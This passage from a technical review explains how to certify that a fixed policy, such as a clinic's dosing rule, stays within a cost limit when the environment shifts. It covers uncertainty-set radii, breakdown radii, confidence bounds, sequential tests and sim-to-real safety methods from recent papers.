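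A set that contains the whole new environment can be much larger than necessary to certify the limit. The branch with 20% unusual cases has a KL divergence of 0.044 from the old clinic. A set of that radius that allows any change has a worst-case harm rate of 12.7%, although the true rate at that branch is 7%. For this dosing rule, a radius of 0.004 would have been enough to cover the 7%. The clinic could therefore calculate, for each earlier branch, the smallest radius whose worst case covers the rule's harm rate there. It would have to repeat the calculation for every new rule, with reliable estimates of that rule's harm rate at each branch.

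### A budget for lost performance

Blanchet and colleagues describe choosing the radius as more of a managerial decision than a scientific one. Their second method needs no data from other environments. The analyst finds the best robust policy at each radius and plots its worst-case reward. The drop from the value at radius zero is the reward given up for robustness, which they compare to an insurance premium. A manager decides how large a drop to accept, and the analyst takes the largest radius that stays within that limit. If the environment does not change, the organisation loses less than the limit, because the robust policy does better in the old environment than in its worst case.

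This method bases the radius on how much the manager is willing to pay, so two clinics with different budgets would get different radii for the same branch. Because the calculation doesn't use any information about the new environment, a clinic would get the same radius for a branch across the street as for one in another country.

The method is even less suitable for certifying a fixed policy. The KL radius is 0.008 if the clinic accepts a worst case three points above the nominal 5%, and 0.021 if it accepts five points. At five points the rule passes automatically, because that is exactly the gap between the nominal rate and the limit. The method also gives the smallest radii to the policies that are most sensitive to change. A rule that harms routine and unusual patients equally often would get an unlimited radius for the case mix, while the clinic's own rule would get a small one at the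 same branch.

Robust satisficing, a related approach, starts from an acceptable cost instead of a radius. It looks for the decision whose cost rises most slowly above that level as the environment moves away from the nominal one. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares it with ordinary distributionally robust optimisation when the analyst misjudges the size of the shift. Satisficing can do better when the radius is much too small, but the ordinary method does better once the radius exceeds the true shift, because its uncertainty set then contains the deployment environment. If the radius is far too large, excess conservatism becomes the ordinary method's main source of error. These results concern the quality of decisions. In certification, using too small a radius can lead to approving a harmful rule, while using too large a radius can only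 lead to rejecting a safe one.

### The breakdown radius

The clinic can report the breakdown radius, the largest radius at which the worst-case cost stays within the limit, instead of choosing a radius. For the clinic's rule, the breakdown radius has the following values, before any allowance for sampling error.

| What may change | Set | Breakdown radius | Environment at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
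| Anything | KL | 0.021 | Harm is twice as common |
| Anything | Chi-square | 0.053 | Harm is twice as common |
| Anything | Ratio bound | 2 | Harm is twice as common |
| Anything | Total variation | 0.05 | Harm is twice as common |
| Outcomes only | KL in each group | 0.025 | Harm rises to 7.5% in routine cases and 33% in unusual ones |
| Case mix only | KL | 0.227 | Unusual cases rise from 10% to 35% |

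The first value follows from the fact that the worst environment in a KL set only changes how common harm is. The breakdown radius is therefore the divergence between a 10% and a 5% harm rate:

$$0.1\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.9\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx0.021 .$$

The case-mix radius comes from the share of unusual cases that raises the overall harm rate to 10%. That share is 35%, and its divergence from the nominal 10% is

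$$0.35\log\frac{0.35}{0.10}+0.65\log\frac{0.65}{0.90}\approx0.227 .$$

The second radius is eleven times the first, although the rule and the data are the same. The larger radius, 0.227, depends on the assumption that the doses affect each kind of patient exactly as before. A clinic that reported 0.227 without stating this assumption would make its rule look much safer than the evidence supports.

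The last column is usually more useful than the radius. Few doctors could judge whether a KL divergence of 0.227 is likely, but they may know whether 35% of a branch's patients could be unusual. The rule's cost exceeds the limit at the new branch where the share is 40%.

The rule can still meet the limit in an environment outside the breakdown radius. For example, it meets the limit at the branch with 20% unusual cases, but the certificate doesn't cover that branch, which lies outside the radius of 0.021 for arbitrary changes.

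Allowing for sampling error lowers both breakdown radii. With 2,000 matching cases, the upper bound on the nominal harm rate is 5.8%, and the radius for arbitrary changes falls from 0.021 to 0.013. For changes in case mix, the simultaneous upper bounds on the harm rate are 3.8% for routine patients and 28.8% for unusual ones. These bounds reduce the largest acceptable share of unusual patients from 35% to about 25%. If we treat their nominal share of 10% as known, the case-mix radius falls from 0.227 to 0.090. This radius falls more steeply because it depends on the harm rate among unusual patients, which the clinic estimates from only about 200 matching cases.

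A breakdown radius measures how much change the rule can tolerate. To judge whether to expect more change than that, the clinic has to compare the radius with other evidence, such as the shifts at earlier branches. When a policy acts over many steps, the clinic should also check whether the radius applies to each step or to the whole treatment.

### Calibration on new data

Outcomes from the new branch would be better evidence than differences between old branches. Several methods from 2026 use data to set the size or shape of an uncertainty set, but not all of them address a changed environment.

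Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start with a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes for each context. They then collect labelled cases from the target population and find the percentile of each actual outcome in its predicted distribution. If the model is right, the percentiles are spread evenly. If too many outcomes fall in the upper tail, the method learns a correction that moves the predictions upward and reshapes the set around them. For outcomes with a range of $R$, the radius is

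$$R\left[r_n+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right],$$

where $r_n$ bounds the error of the learned correction and $m$ is the number of outcomes that the analyst simulates from the model. The second term only reflects computing effort. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the set contains the true distribution of outcomes in the given context. The worst-case cost is then a valid upper bound on the expected cost of the chosen decision. The radius shrinks with more data because the data come from the target.

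The guarantee is hard for the clinic to use. It requires independent labelled cases and continuous outcomes, so it does not cover a binary harm indicator. It also applies to one context at a time, while the clinic's limit is on an average over patients. In one construction from Zhou and colleagues, 200 labelled patients with similar contexts give an $r_n$ of at least 0.10 at $\alpha=0.05$. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, that minimum is twice the five-percentage-point gap between the nominal harm rate and the limit. The method also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, as when a retailer's stock does not affect demand. A dose does affect the outcome, so the clinic would need to extend the method by weighting outcomes from the old rule to represent the new one.

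The practical version of the method has a weaker guarantee. It estimates $r_n$ by refitting the correction on resampled data, and Zhou and colleagues call this radius a proxy. In their experiments, which include planning for power outages in Indianapolis, they instead tune the radius for 90% coverage on earlier or held-out data. They note that covering observed losses is different from containing the whole distribution.

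Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each region its own transport budget, so a large error in one region cannot use up the budget for the others. To set the budgets, they assume the true distribution belongs to a known family. They simulate many samples from members of the family, measure how far each sample is from the distribution it came from, and choose budgets that cover the required share of samples. This calibration covers only sampling error, because each sample comes from the same distribution that the set has to contain. It also has no analytical finite-sample guarantee.

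The radius can also vary with the context. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a larger radius when forecasts are less reliable. Training aims for the 90th percentile of the forecast error, while also penalizing large radii and accounting for how well the resulting decisions perform. On 515 test observations of a 20-stock portfolio, the radius covered only 75.5% of the errors.

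Guo attributes the shortfall to the size penalty and to tuning for good decisions. But coverage stayed at about 75% when he removed either the penalty or the decision-focused training step, so the market may also have changed after the training period. For strict risk control, he recommends adding a conformal calibration step, which would enlarge the radius until the set covers the required share of held-out cases. The usual guarantee for that step assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones, which is false if the environment changes. The guarantee would also apply to individual outcomes, while the clinic's limit is on an expected cost.

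When several sources of data exist, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build one set around each source and keep only the environments in every set. Suppose one source shows that at most 25% of the branch's patients will be unusual, and another shows that the rule harms at most 4% of routine patients and 25% of unusual ones. The first source alone does not limit the harm rate in either group, and the second alone allows an overall rate of up to 25%, since every patient could be unusual. Together they limit the overall rate to $0.75\times4\%+0.25\times25\%\approx9.3\%$.

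Exact computation can become infeasible with many sources, so Şen and colleagues derive upper bounds that are easier to compute. These bounds are suitable for a certificate because they never understate the exact value. But the method takes each source's radius as an input, and a single radius that is too small can exclude the true environment. The chances of error also add up, so if two sets each have 95% coverage, their intersection is guaranteed only 90% coverage.

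### Choosing the radius after seeing the result

Suppose the clinic computes 95% bounds at five radii and picks one to report. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low. But the clinic is more likely to pick a bound that looks good, and some bounds look good because they are too low by chance. If the errors at the five radii were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 23%. Bounds from the same log share much of their error, so the actual chance is lower, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies to the reported bound. Zhou and colleagues give a similar warning about choosing a smoothing parameter using the same outcomes used to compute the bound.

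The simplest solution is to fix the radius in advance or choose it with separate data. Otherwise, the clinic needs a bound that holds at all the radii it considers. For five radii chosen in advance, it can compute each bound at 99% confidence, which raises the bound at $\delta=0.01$ from 9.4% to 9.8%.

The clinic doesn't need this correction for a harm indicator if it derives every bound from the same upper limit on the nominal harm rate. The worst case in a KL set rises with the nominal rate, so if the true nominal rate is at most 5.8%, the bounds at all radii are valid together. For costs that vary in size, a confidence band around the whole cost distribution, like the one in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, has the same effect.

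The inequality behind the KL dual offers another way. For any $a>0$ fixed in advance, every environment $P$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_P[C]\le a\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{C/a}\big]+a\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The clinic only has to estimate the first term, so one confidence bound on that term covers all radii at once. With $a=1.47$ and no sampling error, the harm rate is at most 7% plus 1.47 times the divergence. This bound is nearly exact at the breakdown radius of 0.021, but at 0.2 it gives 36%, while the exact worst case is 24%.

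The breakdown radius is an exception to the general warning. Ordinary 95% upper bounds are enough if the clinic fixed the cost limit in advance and the upper bound never falls as the radius grows. The clinic can then report too large a breakdown radius only if the bound is too low just beyond the true one. The true breakdown radius is unknown, but it does not depend on the log, so the chance of this error is at most 5%. This exception does not hold if the clinic also chooses among several limits or several kinds of set after seeing the results.

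These corrections account only for sampling error. If the clinic shrinks the radius until its rule passes, a simultaneous bound still guarantees the cost limit for every environment in the smaller set. But the clinic then has no reason to believe that the new branch is one of those environments.

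## From a worst-case estimate to a decision on the cost limit

The clinic needs a procedure that turns a worst-case estimate into a decision and keeps the probability of approving a harmful rule small. It also has to know what to do when the log contains no harm, when there are several limits, and when the rule comes from a simulator.

### The approval procedure

The procedure has four steps.

1. Before looking at the test log, fix the target policy, the definition of cost, the limit $\kappa$, the uncertainty set with its radius, and the allowed error probability $\alpha$.
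2. Compute an upper confidence bound $\overline J$ on the policy's worst-case cost over the set.
3. Approve the policy if $\overline J\le\kappa$.
4. Otherwise issue no certificate and keep the current rule.

A refusal does not show that the policy is harmful. The log may be too small, or the set may contain environments that will never occur. The clinic can collect more data or design a better rule. If it uses the test log to design the new rule, it needs a fresh log to test that rule.

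Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, apply this kind of guarantee to the whole algorithm that turns data into a decision. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour $g$ and an error probability $\delta$, and the designer must ensure that the algorithm returns a solution satisfying $g\le0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They tested an insulin-dosing algorithm of this type in a diabetes simulator. It could improve the treatment after three to six months of data, and in 200 trials its changes to the treatment never made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm's changes often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The environment stayed the same in these trials. To allow for a change, the clinic can define $g$ as the worst-case cost minus $\kappa$.

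### How sampling error reduces the tolerated shift

Suppose the clinic has already tried the new rule in a pilot, so the log comes from the target policy itself. The log contains 10,000 cases, 500 of which involved harm. Under the ratio bound, the worst-case harm rate is $\Lambda$ times the nominal rate. The clinic can therefore compute an upper bound on the nominal rate and multiply it by $\Lambda$.

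| Method | Upper bound on the nominal rate | Largest $\Lambda$ within the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 5.36% | 1.87 |
| Exact binomial | 5.37% | 1.86 |
| Hoeffding | 6.22% | 1.61 |
| Infinite data | 5.00% | 2.00 |

The Wald bound's 95% confidence is asymptotic, so it holds approximately once the log is large enough, and rarer harms require larger logs. If the true harm rate is 0.01%, about 37% of logs with 10,000 cases contain no harm. The Wald bound is zero for those logs, so it is too low in at least about 37% of logs instead of the intended 5%.

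Hoeffding's inequality is valid at every sample size, but it allows for the largest possible variance of a harm indicator, 0.25, when the actual variance is 0.0475. Suppose the clinic fixed $\Lambda=1.8$ in advance and the true nominal rate is 5%. The true worst case is then 9%, so the rule should pass. With a log of 10,000 cases, it would pass about 80% of the time using the Wald bound, but only about 0.1% of the time using Hoeffding's.

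The exact binomial bound is the highest harm rate at which the log would still have a 5% chance of containing 500 or fewer harmed patients. It is valid at every sample size and nearly as tight as the Wald bound, so it is the best choice here. It requires independent, unweighted cases with a cost of 0 or 1. For weighted logs and treatments with many steps, the clinic usually has to choose between a loose finite-sample bound and an asymptotic one, such as the Wald interval for the orthogonal estimator.

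### When the log contains no harm

The exact bound also solves the problem of logs without harm, for which the plug-in KL bound was zero at every radius. If the nominal harm rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

$$\bar p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 10,000 harmless cases, $\bar p$ is about 0.03%. The highest harm rate within a KL radius of $\delta=0.2$ around $\bar p$ is about 4.9%, so the rule passes. This worst-case rate is more than 160 times $\bar p$, while the ratio bound with $\Lambda=2$ would give only 0.06%.

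With 100 harmless cases, $\bar p$ is 3.0% and the worst case at $\delta=0.2$ is about 19%, so the rule fails. The rule needs about 540 harmless cases to pass at this radius. If 10,000 harmless cases come from the old rule instead, only the roughly 2,000 with matching doses count, and the worst case is 6.9%.

A similar fix works for costs that vary in size. In the earlier example, costs can reach 1,000 but the largest in the log is 200. With 10,000 logged cases from the target policy, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of nominal cases cost more than 200. In any environment within a KL radius of 0.2, at most 4.9% of cases can then cost more than 200. If each of those costs 1,000 and every other case costs 200, the average is about 239. This bound is crude, but unlike the plug-in bound it allows for costs the clinic hasn't seen.

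### Checking a log that is still growing

A clinic might want to check the bound every month and approve the rule as soon as it passes. With ordinary 95% bounds, each check gives a harmful rule another chance to pass by luck. Tangri and Calliess (2026) avoid this in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* by using a betting method that remains valid however often the analyst checks.

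For the clinic with $\Lambda=1.8$, the nominal harm rate must be below $m=10\%/1.8\approx5.6\%$. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that it is. After each case with cost $Y$, the capital is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda\,(m-Y),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the case. If the true rate is $m$ or higher, the bets are fair or losing, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The clinic can therefore approve the rule at the first moment the capital reaches 20. If the true rate is 5%, the best fixed stake is about 0.106. Each harmless case then raises the capital by 0.6%, each harmful one cuts it by 10%, and reaching 20 takes about 9,900 cases on average.

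Tangri and Calliess also cover an unlimited sequence of candidate policies. They split a total error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, and release one share after each promotion. When a test promotes its candidate, its error allowance carries over to the next test. After a refusal, the next candidate can be tested on the same log, provided that nobody used the log or the test result to train or choose that candidate.

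### Several limits

Suppose the clinic's rule can cause bleeding or clotting, and the clinic sets a separate limit of 8% for each. Among type A patients, 10% bleed and 2% develop clots, and the rates are reversed for type B. If type B patients can make up anything from 30% to 70% of the total, the bleeding rate is highest when they make up 30%, and the clotting rate is highest when they make up 70%. Each cost has its own worst environment, but the rate is 7.6% in both cases, so both limits hold in every environment in the set.

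Adding the clinic's separate bounds gives 15.2%, which is too pessimistic because the total rate of bleeding and clotting is 12% at every mix of patients. If the clinic limits the total to 13%, it should treat the total as a single cost and find its worst case directly. The same applies to net benefit, since the environment with the lowest reward may not be the one with the highest cost.

If the clinic approves a fixed rule only when the rule passes every test, an ordinary 95% bound is enough for each limit. The clinic can approve a rule that breaks the bleeding limit only if the bleeding bound is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. The clinic needs higher confidence for each bound only if it wants to claim that all the bounds hold at once.

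### Finding a policy that meets robust limits

So far the policy has been fixed. An organisation may also want to find the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that meet all the limits:

$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal U}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{P\in\mathcal U}J_i(\pi,P)\le\kappa_i\ \text{ for every }i,$$

where $R$ is the expected reward. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, uses the same form, with a cost in place of the reward, for problems such as when to replace a machine. Even for sets that treat each state separately, the exact reformulation is non-convex, so solvers have no general guarantee of finding the best policy quickly. It also considers only stationary policies, although policies that change over time can do better.

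Many algorithms for ordinary constrained problems replace each limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the excess cost, then maximise the Lagrangian, which is the reward minus these penalties. Under mild conditions, strong duality holds, which means that the right $\lambda$ gives the same optimal value as the limit. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that strong duality can fail in the robust problem.

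The paper's example has two states, which we can think of as a machine that is either producing or in maintenance. Each step of production earns 1, and the operator must ensure a minimum amount of maintenance. This minimum is a cost limit with the sign reversed. At each productive step the operator can request maintenance, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After one step of maintenance, production resumes. The worst case for production is a success probability of 75%, and the worst case for maintenance is 25%. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst cases are as follows.

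| Policy | Production | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Never request | 2.000 | 0 |
| Request 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Always request | 1.455 | 0.222 |

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a maintenance requirement of 1, which no policy can meet, but the gap also exists for achievable requirements. If the requirement is 0.1, the middle policy is the best stationary one, with production of 1.727. The Lagrangian method gives 1.755 because it effectively averages the first and last rows. At the corresponding Lagrange multiplier, about 2.45, "never request" and "always request" tie for the highest Lagrangian value, and the middle policy scores lower than both. An algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian at this multiplier would therefore return either a policy that breaks the requirement or one that gives up too much production.

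The operator could achieve 1.755 by choosing between the two extreme policies at random before starting, with a 45% chance of "always request". This works only if the worst-case environment cannot depend on the result of the draw. Choosing at random may be acceptable for a fleet of machines, but a hospital might not want to pick its treatment rule by lottery. The gap matters only for finding a policy, because the clinic can check a fixed policy against its limits without a Lagrangian.

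Ma and colleagues' own algorithm does not use Lagrange multipliers. At each round it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value on each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it either raises its reward target or works towards the current one, and it keeps the best acceptable policy found. Under the theorem, the final policy may still violate a constraint by up to the sum of two amounts, one that shrinks with the number of rounds and one proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. More rounds do not reduce the second amount, so the policy still needs a separate test before deployment.

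The method was compared with a non-robust version in two small simulations. In a gridworld, with training on firm ground and testing on slippery ground, the robust method learned a longer, safer path, while the non-robust one took the shortest path past the obstacles. In mountain car, where going too fast incurred a cost, the robust policy incurred much less cost than the non-robust one when gravity was raised by 20%. The results include average costs and rewards, but not how often a trained policy broke its cost limit.

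### From a simulator to a real robot

Robotics offers more direct tests, because researchers can train a policy in a simulator and then measure its cost on a real machine. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many simulators with different physical parameters. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example why this can fail. An action leads to a costly state with probability 55% in every simulator but 60% in reality, and the limit allows 55%. Any average over the simulators is also 55%, so the action appears to meet the limit when in reality it exceeds it.

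SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. At each training step, several simulators predict the next state, and the method adds a multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost. The justification is a bound of the form

$$J(\pi,P^*)\le \mathbb E_\xi\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[W(P_\xi,P^*)\big],$$

where $P^*$ is the real environment, $P_\xi$ a random simulator, $W$ the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, and $L$ limits how quickly future cost changes from one state to another. The guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the last term. Nobody can verify this in simulation alone, since simulators that share the same error can agree with each other.

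As and colleagues ran five trials of each policy on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the limit on both machines. Domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on the real machines. In six simulated tasks, SPiDR met every limit and domain randomisation met none. Most of these simulated tests changed a physical property that had been constant in training. In one navigation task, for example, joint damping fell by up to 40%. For the simulated race car, the test environment included tyre forces that were missing from the training model.

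These are good results for a method that trains only in simulation, but they are averages over a few runs and depended partly on real data. To choose the size of the penalty, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real system and lowering it until the cost approaches the limit. A robotics laboratory can do this with a toy car, but a clinic cannot test smaller and smaller penalties on patients.

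### Testing the candidate before it acts

Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, trains candidate policies in a simulator but tests them on records from the real environment, where a safe policy is already running. It reweights those records to estimate each candidate's cost, then applies the betting test. A poor simulator can therefore produce candidates that fail, but it does not weaken the test.

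Each of their three benchmarks had a deliberately optimistic simulator, and they ran each method 20 times on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Main changes from simulator to production | Cost limit | Share of weight kept after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Motor gain 10–30% higher | 5 | 80% |
| Navigation | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, one-step delay | 8 | 92% |
| Icy grid | Chance that a move succeeds 30–40% instead of 50% | 1.4 | 98% |

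In all three, Dejavu kept the risk of ever deploying an unsafe policy within its 10% allowance, according to Tangri and Calliess. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward, and its penalty had to be tuned for each production environment. An older high-confidence test was safe but rarely approved an improvement. A method that learned directly in production earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. Twenty runs are too few to verify a 10% allowance, since even with no violations in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 14%.

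The last column of the table shows a more serious weakness. Dejavu caps the products of policy ratios at about 2.7, and the proof assumes that they never exceed this value. They exceeded it in all three benchmarks, and each cut makes the estimated cost too low. Tangri and Calliess derive an upper bound on this bias. If the same share of weight were kept at every step, the bias could be as large as 20 for the running robot, four times the cost limit. The actual bias may be far smaller, and their separate evaluations of the deployed policies are reassuring, but the 10% guarantee does not strictly apply to these tests. Converting costs to rewards before weighting would avoid the downward bias.

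Many safe policies can fail the test even when its assumptions hold. For the running robot, the first test could use up to 1,024 new runs. By Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the number of runs needed, a candidate could be expected to pass within 1,024 runs only if its average cost were about 3 or less, although the limit is 5.

### Limiting the average cost across logs

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do not simply approve or refuse a new policy. They mix it with a safe one and let the data determine how far to go. If $\pi_0$ is the safe policy and $\pi_1$ the new one, the deployed policy is proportional to

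$$\min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

With $\beta=1.5$, an action that the safe policy takes 20% of the time gets a probability of at most 30% before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method starts with a small $\beta$, which gives nearly the safe policy, and raises it step by step. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's logged losses and averages them with one imaginary case of maximum loss. It stops before this average exceeds the target.

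For a pilot log from the same policy that the clinic will deploy, all the weights are equal. With 500 harmed patients out of 10,000, the adjusted average is $501/10{,}001$, or 5.01%, compared with a Wald bound of 5.36%. The adjusted average is lower because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected loss averaged over all the logs the clinic might have drawn, while the approval procedure limits the chance of deploying a rule that breaks the limit. Suppose a procedure deploys a rule with 5% harm for nine logs out of ten and a rule with 55% harm for the tenth. Its average harm rate is 10%, so it meets a conformal target of 10%, but it deploys a rule that breaks the limit one time in ten.

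The guarantee holds for finite samples, but with an extra term that depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ changes when one logged case is replaced by another. For a 10% target and losses between 0 and 1, an average relative change of 2% adds 1.8 percentage points. The exact weights also take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments. In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecule-design task. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints, but the method could hold this share near a chosen target. The experiments test changes in the policy, and the theory assumes that the environment stays the same.

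### Which guarantees a fixed log can support

| Approach | What it needs | What it guarantees | Changes in the environment covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust upper bound | A fixed log | A small chance of approving a policy over the limit | All those in the uncertainty set |
| Tangri and Calliess | Production runs of a safe policy, and a source of candidates | A small chance of ever deploying a policy over the limit | None after the test |
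| Prinster and colleagues | Data from a safe policy | An average loss near the target | None |
| As and colleagues | Simulators, and real trials to tune the penalty | An expected cost within the limit if the penalty is large enough | Differences between the simulators and reality that the penalty covers |
| Ma and colleagues | New samples for each policy during training | Approximate compliance, with an error that grows with the set | All those in the uncertainty set |

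The first three approaches can work from existing records, although Tangri and Calliess's test may need more runs of the safe policy before it can approve a candidate. The last two are ways to train a policy. A clinic with a good simulator could use either one to propose a dosing rule, then freeze the rule and put it through the approval procedure with real records.

The clinic can make the second and third approaches protect against a changed environment by lowering their targets. If costs are never negative and no course of treatment can become more than $\Lambda$ times as likely, the expected cost can rise at most $\Lambda$-fold. With $\Lambda=1.5$ and a limit of 10%, the clinic would set the target at 6.7%. $\Lambda$ applies to the whole course of treatment, not to each step.
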